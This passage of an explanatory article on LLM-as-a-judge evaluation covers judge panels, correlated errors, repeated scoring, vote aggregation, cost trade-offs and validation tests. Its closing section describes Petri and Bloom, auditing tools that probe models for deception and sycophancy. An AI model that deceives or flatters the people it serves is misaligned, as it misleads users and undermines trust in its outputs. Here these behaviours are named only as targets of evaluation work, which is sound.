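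The panel ranked models better than single judges did. Its Arena-Hard ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.778 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.730 for its best member and 0.667 for GPT-4. It also treated the candidates more evenly. On questions that required several searches, the gap between its scores and human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across candidates, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

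At 2024 prices, the three small models together cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. But the saving came from using cheap models, and any one of them alone would have cost even less.

### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent such judges are. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their most common label.

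For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, φ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same items. The average on MNLI was 0.391. This determines how much an average over the panel varies. If each vote has variance v, the average of k votes has variance

(v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ].

An average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

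n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Nine judges with φ = 0.391 therefore give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Three judges give 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68, close to the average of 1.69 that Kohli measured across all possible panels of three. Five judges give almost 2. Adding more judges cannot raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6, unless the new ones are less correlated with the rest.

Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, and compared each panel's accuracy with that of a simulated panel of independent judges with the same error rates.

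| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best member | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. Removing a judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

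Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average panel of seven. The best models probably fail on the same difficult items.

### How far the result carries over

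Most of these data are inference labels on which people disagree, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset with the most human disagreement, and on 22 no label was chosen by at least half the annotators. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. RewardBench, the dataset closest to ordinary pairwise judging, had the fewest effective votes of all the datasets.

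Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three inference tasks. By Kohli's measure, the panel had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They then measured how closely the judges' votes matched the split among people, for example 60%, 30% and 10% across three labels. By this standard, the panel was worth not much more, between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people. On 1,000 comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 judges had 1.68 effective votes.

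Comparing the panel with its best member is a stricter test than it looks, because an evaluator can identify that member only with labelled data. The published error rates imply that the average judge was right on 67.5% of MNLI items, so the panel beat a randomly chosen member by 4.5 points on average. Results on other datasets would not have reliably identified the best judge either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on RewardBench and SNLI, but it scored 68.3% on MNLI, almost 4 points below the panel. Without labels from the task at hand, a panel protects against picking a poor judge.

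With labels, an evaluator can also choose a better panel. Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five or seven judges, and the most accurate individual judges never formed the best panel. Replacing one or two of them with weaker but less similar judges raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so part of this gain may be luck.

### Errors that a panel removes and errors that it keeps

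A judge's error on a score can be split into a bias B that all judges share, a bias of its own with standard deviation τ across judges, and noise with standard deviation σ between runs. If the judges are otherwise equally good, the typical error of an average over k judges is

√[B² + (τ² + σ²)/k].

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not B.

Most of the bias from family preference shrinks when judges are combined in a panel. Suppose one of three judges gives a related candidate a win rate 6.7 points higher than unrelated judges do, the average lift in *Who Judges Matters*. Averaging the three win rates reduces the advantage to 2.2 points. Under majority voting, the related judge's vote affects the result only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, and the favouritism is no stronger on those pairs than elsewhere, the advantage is about 2 points.

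The advantage disappears only if every candidate has the same number of judges from its own family on the panel. A panel drawn from three companies puts a candidate from a fourth at a disadvantage. *Who Judges Matters* used four judges, one from each candidate's family, as a balanced reference and found that panel composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. This figure measures how sensitive the results are to the choice of judges, not how many were wrong. The panel was a poor standard of correctness, since it matched the human verdict on only 57.1% of the pairs where two annotators agreed.

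Voting can also remove a single judge's quirks, such as an unusually strong preference for markdown, if the other judges don't share them. But in 2026 Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their judges were biased against padding, emotional tone and citations in better answers, and voting cannot remove biases that every judge shares. A majority vote can even make such errors more common, as it can with repeated votes from one judge.

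Judges of different kinds can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three LLM judges 84 cases that a typed decision model had confidently gotten wrong. The LLM judges made the same mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, a vote by the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, at several times the cost. At least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases, but this is little evidence that a better way of combining verdicts could do much better. If seven judges chose pass or fail by tossing coins, at least one would also be right 99% of the time.

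### Different judges or more calls to one judge

Calling one judge k times reduces only the noise, so the typical error becomes

√[B² + τ² + σ²/k].

The table extends the earlier example of averaged scores, with noise of σ = 0.6 and an invented bias of half a point. Here the bias has a part that all judges share, B = 0.3, and a part specific to each judge, τ = 0.4, which combine to give √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

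| Scores averaged | One judge, repeated | Different judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Adding different judges is better here than calling the first judge more times, because the judges are equally accurate. If the added judges are much less accurate than the first, more calls to the first may help more.

The same difference appears in the number of effective votes, meaning how many independent votes would carry the same information. In the judge-upgrade study, repeated votes by the Qwen3 judges had error correlations of about 0.95, so three votes counted as 1.03 effective votes. For the MiniMax judges, with correlations of about 0.68, three votes counted as 1.27. Votes from three of Kohli's judges counted as 1.68. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a report by the company Squoosh, Gemini 3 Flash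 predicted which of two web pages had won a real test with customers. Its 16 votes per test counted as about two effective votes.

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the same judge helps on pairs that the judge usually gets right, hurts on pairs that it usually gets wrong, and changes little where its verdict hardly varies. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) makes this point formally and shows that voting can improve accuracy only slightly when the calls are highly correlated.

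The measured gains vary accordingly. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority of three runs was more accurate than a typical single run. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), repeated votes helped, especially on coding tasks, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found only small, uncertain gains when models labeled contract clauses. Yagubyan recommends 10 to 20 votes when an evaluator needs high confidence, but bases this on how well a vote reproduces the judge's own verdict over 50 runs, which measures stability rather than accuracy.

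### Why repeated scoring helped GPT-5.4 so much

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge on about 1,750 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with four answers, one of which is known to be best. GPT-5.4 scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. It identified the best answer in 71.7% of cases with one score per answer and in 81.5% with the average of eight scores, a gain of 9.8 points. In the judge-upgrade study, by contrast, using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar by only 1.9 points.

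Much of the gain comes from counting ties as errors. A case was correct only if the best answer alone had the highest score, and averaging the scores cut ties from 20.4% of cases to 4.5%. If ties had instead been broken at random, and every tie was between the best answer and one rival, averaging would have raised accuracy from 81.9% to 83.8%, about 2 points. If every tie was among all four answers, accuracy would have risen from 76.8% to 82.6%, about 6 points. The gain would be larger if some ties did not include the best answer.

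The remaining gain may come from averaging scores instead of counting votes, because averaging recovers a small but consistent preference that whole-number scores hide. Suppose the best answer gets a 9 on 40% of calls and an 8 on the rest, while its rival gets a 9 on only 10%. With one call each, the best answer wins 36% of the time, ties 58% and loses 6%. When each answer's score is the average of eight calls, the best answer wins 88% of the time, ties 8% and loses 4%. Using each answer's most common score instead would usually give both an 8, however many calls the judge made.

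Results at different temperatures fit this explanation. Scores vary less between calls at temperature zero, and averaging added only 4.6 points there, even though single scores were about as accurate as at higher temperatures.

Accuracy rose in all five categories of the benchmark, by between 4.8 points (safety) and 13.7 points (maths), so the subject matter explains less of the gain. The format of the task probably matters more, because a judge that has to choose between two answers can't give them equal scores when its preference is weak. Lail and Markham's main results don't include a majority vote over the same scores, so it is unclear how much each effect contributed to their gain. They also switched off reasoning, which might have reduced the noise by itself.

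Repeated scoring was still good value for small models. Eight scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8% accuracy at 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 score, and most of the benefit came from the first three scores. Adding one sentence about what mattered in each category, such as valid reasoning in maths, raised GPT-5.4's single-score accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% at little extra cost.

### Combining the votes

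Panels usually decide pass/fail verdicts and pairwise choices by simple majority. For scores, averaging keeps more information, but it gives a judge whose scores range from 2 to 10 more influence than one that stays between 7 and 9. Subtracting each judge's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores gives the judges equal influence. If a judge gives almost every answer the same score, however, this can give its few different scores too much weight.

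An evaluator who has human labels can also weight the judges by accuracy. If the judges' errors are independent, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability p is log[p/(1 − p)]. A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, and one with 70% accuracy gets 0.85. Two judges at 70% can't outvote one at 90%, so the weighted panel always follows the best judge and avoids the loss in the earlier example.

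Weighting judges' votes helps less when the judges share errors. On MNLI, weighting by accuracy raised the accuracy of Kohli's panel from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement without human labels, reached only 70.7%. Such methods can overestimate the reliability of judges that make the same errors.

Under a stricter rule, an answer passes only if every judge passes it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this rule for database code, where accepting a faulty program does more harm than rejecting a good one. The table shows how the rule works with judges that each pass 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones.

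| Rule | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 20% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| All three, independent errors | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Either rule, identical errors | 90% | 20% |

Real panels fall between the last row and the rows for independent errors, so an evaluator who assumes independence will expect far fewer bad answers to pass than actually do.

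### What unanimity is worth

Unanimous verdicts are more likely to be right than split ones, but they can still be wrong. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest. An evaluator who can check only some of the verdicts would therefore find many more errors by checking the split ones. But if the judges had made their errors independently, only about 0.02% of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, instead of 9.1%.

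Repeated calls to the same model can also agree on a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues asked each model 93 contract questions 12 times, in four slightly different formats. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time on 76 questions and was right on 92% of those. A typed decision model was more consistent, giving the same answer every time on 84 questions, but it was right on only 80% of those.

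Dooskin gives a more extreme example. On 33 web page tests with unanimous votes, the judge was right 75.8% of the time, while always choosing the new version of the page would have been right 93.9% of the time. An earlier run was also unanimous on 31 of these tests and reached the same verdict on all 31. The sample is small, and predicting customers' behaviour from screenshots is much harder than grading an answer. People can share errors too. Fifteen web design experts agreed moderately on the same kind of task (kappa 0.53) but did no better than chance.

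### Learning how to read a panel

With labelled examples, an evaluator can learn how each pattern of votes relates to human preferences. The most flexible method is a table that lists, for every combination of verdicts, how often people preferred the first answer. It can capture cases where one judge is reliable only when another disagrees. But seven judges that can each answer A, B or tie produce 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, so a few hundred labels leave most of the table empty.

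*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler methods, such as averaged or weighted votes, on four datasets with 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The simpler methods had a lower squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. On LLMBar with 300 labels, the error was 0.186 for the simpler methods and 0.203 for the table. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the two were almost equal. The table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a complicated interaction between six judges, but only once there were enough labels to cover the combinations.

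The paper recommends starting with a strong single judge and a simple average, and adding complexity only if it improves results on labels set aside for testing. A rule of thumb is to use a quarter of the labels to choose the judges, half to fit the method and a quarter to check it.

### When to stop adding judges

The same three researchers ask in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) which judges are worth calling at all. They call a judge a copy if it adds nothing to the existing panel, a complement if it helps in general, and a specialist if it helps only on certain kinds of prompts. Their procedure uses labelled examples to build the panel:

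1. Start with no judges and add the one that most reduces the squared error on validation data.
2. Keep adding judges until the best remaining one improves the error by less than a set threshold.
3. Repeat the search within each kind of prompt, and call any specialists only there.

The next table compares the result with the best single judge and with the best of several methods that call every judge. The judges were mostly small open models, plus DeepSeek V4 Flash.

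| Dataset | Best single judge | Stopping and routing | Judges called per item | All judges, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (misleading answers) | 0.218 | 0.188 | 3.5 | 0.180 |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 0.118 | 0.109 | 2.3 | 0.107 |
| RewardBench (preferences) | 0.031 | 0.029 | 1.8 | 0.020 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 0.073 | 0.068 | 1.7 | 0.054 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 0.232 | 0.232 | 1.0 | 0.229 |
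| SummEval (summaries) | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.0 | 0.045 |

For Chatbot Arena votes and summaries, one judge did practically as well as seven. On LLMBar, calling specialists for particular kinds of prompts raised accuracy from 68% to 73%, which was most of the full panel's benefit, with half the calls. A stricter threshold reached 74% there with two calls. On RewardBench and MATH-500, the full panel had clearly lower errors, so the extra calls may be worth making.

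The researchers also added four exact copies of one judge to the pool. Their procedure ignored the copies. A Dawid-Skene-style method, which weights judges by estimated reliability, counted the duplicate votes as extra evidence, and its error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286.

Routing requires a signal, available before the extra call, that predicts where the first judge will fail. The kind of prompt can be such a signal, but variation in a judge's own scores is a weak one. Lail and Markham used the spread of a small model's repeated scores to decide when to consult GPT-5.4. The spread predicted errors only slightly better than chance, with a discrimination score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Relative to the cost of a single GPT-5.4 score, one version of this scheme reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the cost, while averaging eight scores from the small model alone reached 79.2% at 1.2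 times the cost.

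## Deciding between one judge, a panel and people

Extra LLM judges cost money, and human judges cost much more. Whether either is worth paying for depends on how much they reduce the chance of a wrong decision and how serious the mistake would be.

### When a panel pays for itself

A panel is worth its price when

(p_one − p_panel) × L > extra cost.

Here p_one is the chance of a wrong decision with one judge, and p_panel is the chance with a panel. L is the expected loss from a wrong decision, which is lower if someone is likely to notice the error and can reverse it.

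Suppose a team runs a regression test, comparing a chatbot's new version with the old one on 500 prompts to make sure it has not become worse. At the October 2026 prices given earlier, 500 verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $3.64. A panel that adds GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $5.68, which is $2.04 more. If the old version deserves to win 53% of comparisons and the single judge has a J of 0.70, the new version wrongly comes out ahead 17.4% of the time. If the panel raises J to 0.75, this falls to 15.7%. The panel is then worth the extra $2.04 if a wrong decision would cost more than about $120.

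The same $2.04 would buy about 280 more verdicts from Sonnet. With 780 prompts, the single judge picks the wrong version 12% of the time, so a team with spare prompts should use them before adding a panel. Setting up the panel may also cost more than running it. Two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would raise the break-even loss to about $12,000 for a single test, or about $240 if the team spread that cost over 100 tests.

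The calculation changes when a judge checks ten million live answers, for example to decide which ones a chatbot may send, and each verdict is a separate decision. Sonnet alone would cost $72,800 and the panel $113,500, a difference of $40,700, or about 0.4 cents per verdict. If the panel prevents 2 errors per 100 verdicts, each prevented error costs about 20 cents. If it prevents 2 per 1,000, which is how much Kohli's nine judges gained over their best member on MNLI, each costs about $2. That is worth paying to stop dangerous advice, but probably not to correct a wrong topic label. Calling the two extra judges on only a tenth of the answers would cut their cost to about $4,100, provided the team can tell which tenth needs them.

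A team needs fairly few human labels to measure how much more accurate the panel is than the single judge. For pass/fail verdicts, people need to label only the answers on which the two disagree, because they are equally accurate on the rest. Suppose they disagree on 160 of 2,000 answers, and people side with the panel 100 times and with the single judge 60 times. The panel is then 2 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points. In the study of feedback on student programs, experts needed six to seven minutes per label. At an assumed $50 an hour, 160 such labels would cost about $900.

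### Five questions in order

Few teams know p_one and p_panel in advance, but they can answer the questions in this table. Studies support the individual steps, but the order of the steps and the way the answers combine are based on reasoning and have not been tested.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a program or a known answer show whether the output is right? | Use that check instead of a judge | Go to 2 |
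| 2. Does the judge share a family with a candidate? | Use a judge from another family, or a mixed panel if all good judges are related to a candidate; then go to 3 | Go to 3 |
| 3. Is the observed gap larger than plausible bias plus sampling error? | Go to 4 | Add prompts, a mixed panel or human labels, depending on the cause; then go to 4 |
| 4. Would someone notice a wrong decision and be able to reverse it cheaply? | Go to 5 | Get human labels for a sample |
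| 5. Will many small verdicts add up, as when they train a model? | Get human labels before using the verdicts, and test the result with a different judge | Keep the choice made so far; one judge is enough if question 3 raised no problem |

Direct checks come first because even accurate judges miss errors that a program would catch, as GPT-5 did with some of its own failing code. Many answers can only be partly checked by a program. For these, the University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends that a person list the facts a good answer must contain and an LLM check whether each one is there. For the question about freezing rice, the list would include cooling it quickly. This narrows the judge's task, but question 2 still applies because some judges favour their own answers even on yes/no requirements.

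If a judge is related to a candidate, replacing it can work better than adding judges. In the earlier example, a judge that favoured the weaker of two close systems by 5 points put the wrong one ahead in 80% of tests with 500 prompts. Averaging its pass rates with those of two unrelated judges would reduce the advantage to 1.7 points and the share of wrong results to about a third. Using a single unrelated judge of equal accuracy instead would reduce that share to 15% without extra verdicts. When a panel is necessary, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving out the vote of any judge related to the system under evaluation.

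For question 3, a cautious rule is to trust the order of two candidates only if

observed gap > b + 1.96 × standard error,

where b is the largest advantage that bias could plausibly give the leader. With 500 comparisons, the second term is about 4.3 points. If b is 6.7 points, the average family lift in *Who Judges Matters*, a candidate needs a win rate of at least 61% to be safely ahead. The factor 1.96 is the usual convention for 95% confidence. The value of b is a judgment, and 6.7 is far too low for a judge like GPT-5.6 Sol in the medical study.

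When the gap is too small, more prompts help if the standard error is large, and a mixed panel helps if the bias is specific to one judge. If a team suspects that current judges share a bias, such as the bias against citations, it needs human labels.

Question 4 comes from the formula for expected loss, not from experiments on judges. If nobody would notice a bad decision afterwards, people have to look for errors beforehand. Dietz and colleagues warn of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people trust an LLM's labels without examining them. Labellers should therefore give their own verdicts before they see the judge's.

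Question 5 matters because bias does not cancel out over thousands of verdicts. A model trained on the verdicts of a judge that marks answers down for citations will learn to leave them out. Dietz and colleagues show what can happen when the same judge then evaluates the result. They had an LLM judge called Umbrela reorder the results of search systems from a 2024 public competition. Human assessors found the reordered results better, so the judge was useful as a component. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered systems, its scores ranked 18% of pairs of systems differently from people's scores, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Umbrela gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, while people gave them 0.68 to 0.72. Nobody trained a model in this experiment, but training on a judge's verdicts also adapts a system to what the judge scores highly, so the same problem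 is likely.

### Tests of whether a judge can replace a person

Several published procedures help a team decide whether a judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces the best known of these, the alt-test, which compares an LLM with individual human labellers. The test needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled.

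1. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how well that person's label matches the labels of the others, and do the same for the LLM's label.
2. Calculate ρ_LLM, the share of items on which the LLM matches the others at least as well as the person does, and ρ_person, the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_LLM is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the LLM.
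4. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The winning rate ω is the share of people that the LLM beats, and the LLM passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Suppose a doctor matches colleagues better than the LLM does on 20 of 100 items, the LLM does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Then ρ_LLM is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.85. The LLM beats this doctor if the allowance ε is 0.2 but not if it is 0.1.

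Calderon and colleagues suggest, as rules of thumb, an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Almost every model they examined passed with an ε above 0.3, and almost none with one below 0.05. The allowance is largest for experts because their labels cost the most and are the most reliable. This makes the test more lenient in fields such as medicine, where errors can also do the most harm. The pass mark of 0.5 is a convention too, and Calderon and colleagues say that evaluators can set a stricter one for high-stakes uses.

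They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench without example labels in the prompt, even though GPT-4 had shown high agreement with people on that benchmark. The best of them, GPT-4o, matched the majority label on 68% of items.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed the requirement that the same people label every item. Each item needs three labels, which can come from anyone. The test replaces one label per item with the judge's and measures the change in Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa that works for more than two raters. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of them, the fall in alpha is smaller than

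margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).

If people agree with an alpha of 0.6, the judge can lower alpha by up to 0.04 and still pass. The factor of 0.1 is still a choice, but it has more support than ε. In simulations with known correct labels, this factor kept the rate of wrongly accepted judges below 5%. The test accepted 88% of judges that were better than the simulated people with 100 items, and 98% with 200 items.

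On real data, 18 models, some from 2026, passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Counting a pass with any of several prompting methods raises this to 95, but it gives each judge several chances. On a set of images with known labels, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

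Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because a judge that labels at random can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1. Alpha was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs. For many comparisons that depend on taste, the test therefore can't show that a judge is adequate.

A judge can pass both tests and still favour one system, because the tests measure average agreement over all items. A team that compares two systems should also check the judge's errors on each system separately.

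Norman and colleagues propose a validation protocol with five steps:

1. Report kappa next to raw agreement.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, without caching.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10.

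Their data strongly support using two benchmarks, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. The values 0.95 and 0.10 are conventions, and a judge with a position bias just under 0.10 can still give the first answer almost 60% of the wins. The protocol also sets no minimum kappa, so it describes how good a judge is but doesn't establish whether that is good enough.

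### Letting the judge pass on hard cases

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method in which a cheap judge compares two responses but gives a verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict. To measure confidence, the method simulates several annotators by prompting the judge up to five times with different sets of example labels, then averages the judge's probabilities for each verdict. For GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, this average predicted agreement with people better than the judge's ordinary probability did, with a discrimination score of 0.72 compared with 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

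The method sets the thresholds using about 500 pairs with human labels. It starts with the strictest threshold, calculates an upper limit on the judge's error rate, and keeps lowering the threshold as long as that limit stays within the target. Suppose the user sets a target of at most 15% errors and a confidence level of 90%. If the judge makes 11 errors in 100 confident verdicts, the upper limit is about 16%, which is too high. If it makes 33 errors in 300, the error rate is the same but the limit is about 14%, so the threshold is acceptable.

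On pairs from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo alone agreed with people 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, a series of three judges (Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo) gave verdicts on 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A simpler threshold for GPT-4 Turbo, set without the upper limit, met the target in only 54% of splits. The series prompted each judge five times, so it cost nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4 for one verdict per pair. With one prompt per judge and a target of 80%, the series gave verdicts on 78% of pairs for about a fifth of GPT-4's cost.

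These judges are old, but the method works with any judge that provides a usable measure of confidence. At the 85% target, it leaves 37% of pairs undecided. People could label the 185 left over from a set of 500, but not the 3.7 million left over from ten million. People also agreed less often on the undecided pairs (82%) than on the others (90%), so many of the undecided pairs were probably close. The guarantee covers only average agreement, so a judge that confidently rejects answers with citations could meet the target and still be unfair to a candidate that cites its sources.

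### Official guidance and two practical positions

Official guidance from the US standards agency NIST and Singapore AISI does not require evaluators to use a panel or to reach a particular level of agreement with people. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until 31 March 2026, describes adoption of its practices as voluntary. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers neither the design of evaluations nor the interpretation of results.

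Practitioners disagree about the best default. For most small and medium-sized companies, hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends having a single domain expert set the standard, such as a lawyer for legal documents. A team can then check one judge against that expert's labels. This avoids long arguments over labels, but it assumes the expert's standard is the right one. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case from a Thai bar exam, in which three examiners gave the same answer scores of 1, 7 and 8, while three LLM judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. A team that relied on the strictest examiner would find the judges far too lenient, while a team that relied on either of the others would find them too strict.

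The other position is to use a panel by default. Dietz and colleagues consider several judges more robust than a single judge from a reserved family, because models from different developers may share training data and preferences. But Kohli's results show that the same overlap limits what a panel can add. Zhu and colleagues suggest researchers report which additional judges were worth calling and why they stopped adding more.

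The case against single-prompt judges is strongest when the judge and the candidate are related or would make the same mistakes. The University of New Hampshire page rejects single-prompt judges altogether, arguing that a judge shares the blind spots of the system it grades and that no better prompt can fix this. That claim is too general, since Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer on 96% of JudgeBench pairs in Norman and colleagues' test.

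On this evidence, one judge checked against labels from the team's own task is a better default than a panel. The labels can reveal a bias that every available judge shares, which a panel would repeat. A panel makes more sense when a team has no labels and can't tell which judge is best, or when every good judge is related to some candidate.

### Choosing between two prompts

One judge is enough for the earlier example of a low-stakes decision, choosing between two prompts for summarising a team's meetings. A program can check how long the summaries are, but not which are more useful. The same model writes both sets, so family preference should affect them about equally. With the summaries in random order, 500 verdicts from Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about 16 cents.

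The exception is when the two prompts produce different styles. If one asks for a warmer tone or links to sources, the judge's bias against these features counts against only that prompt. A colleague should then read about 30 pairs of responses and pick the better one in each, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the colleague and the judge disagree on 21 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the team should rely on its own readers.

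### Publishing a close leaderboard

A public ranking usually includes models from the same developers as the best judges, and many of the gaps between models' scores are small. The publisher can correct an error later, but by then customers may have acted on the ranking. A public ranking therefore needs a panel of judges from different developers, and human labels where the order of closely scored models matters.

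Leaving out related judges fairly is easiest in pairwise judging. A comparison between candidates from two developers omits both developers' judges, so a panel needs judges from five developers to keep three votes. In pointwise judging, omitting a judge can distort the result. Suppose two judges give every answer 8 out of 10 and a stricter one gives every answer 6. Most candidates average 7.3, but one related to the strict judge averages 8 because that judge's score does not count. The publisher would have to adjust for each judge's strictness before averaging the scores.

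No panel can separate candidates when the benchmark has too few prompts, as is the case for most adjacent candidates in Ayyagari's Arena-Hard ranking. A publisher should give such candidates a shared rank. Human labels could separate some of them, but detecting a 4-point lead would take about 460 labels per candidate even with a fairly good judge. That is 9,200 labels for 20 candidates, so it is more practical to collect labels only for the contenders for first place. The publisher also has to revalidate the judge as models improve because, as Dietz and colleagues point out, a judge validated on older systems may not recognize the best new ones.

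### Selecting a medical model

A hospital that chooses a poor model to answer patients' questions could cause serious harm without noticing, because a patient who follows bad advice may never report it. The hospital therefore needs human labels, and the labellers should be clinicians.

A judge that agrees well with people on average can still do poorly on particular criteria. Calderon and colleagues tested models on images of skin lesions, and every model passed on features related to colour but did poorly on those related to shape, including asymmetry and irregular borders. On ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine criteria. These were models from 2024, but the 2026 results also vary by task. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed with an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one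 of their three labels with a judge's lowered it to 0.61 at best. A hospital should therefore test a judge on each criterion that matters, such as correct doses and timely referrals.

An LLM judge can still save clinicians time. A program can compare doses with a reference table, and a judge unrelated to the candidates can remove models that are clearly worse. Clinicians then label a random sample of answers from each finalist without knowing which model wrote them. If they find no dangerous answers among 300 from one model, that model's true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because the upper limit is roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take 3,000 answers. Clinicians will find more dangerous answers if they also read every answer the judge flags, but they need the random sample to estimate how many the judge misses.

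### Auditing a model with Petri or Bloom

Petri and Bloom are open-source tools that test AI models for behaviour such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic developed both and has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. With version 3.0, Anthropic combined the two tools and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as neutral. An auditor model simulates users and tools in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 dimensions, most of them for bad behaviour, each scored from 1 to 10. Its example uses one judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and so does the example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*.

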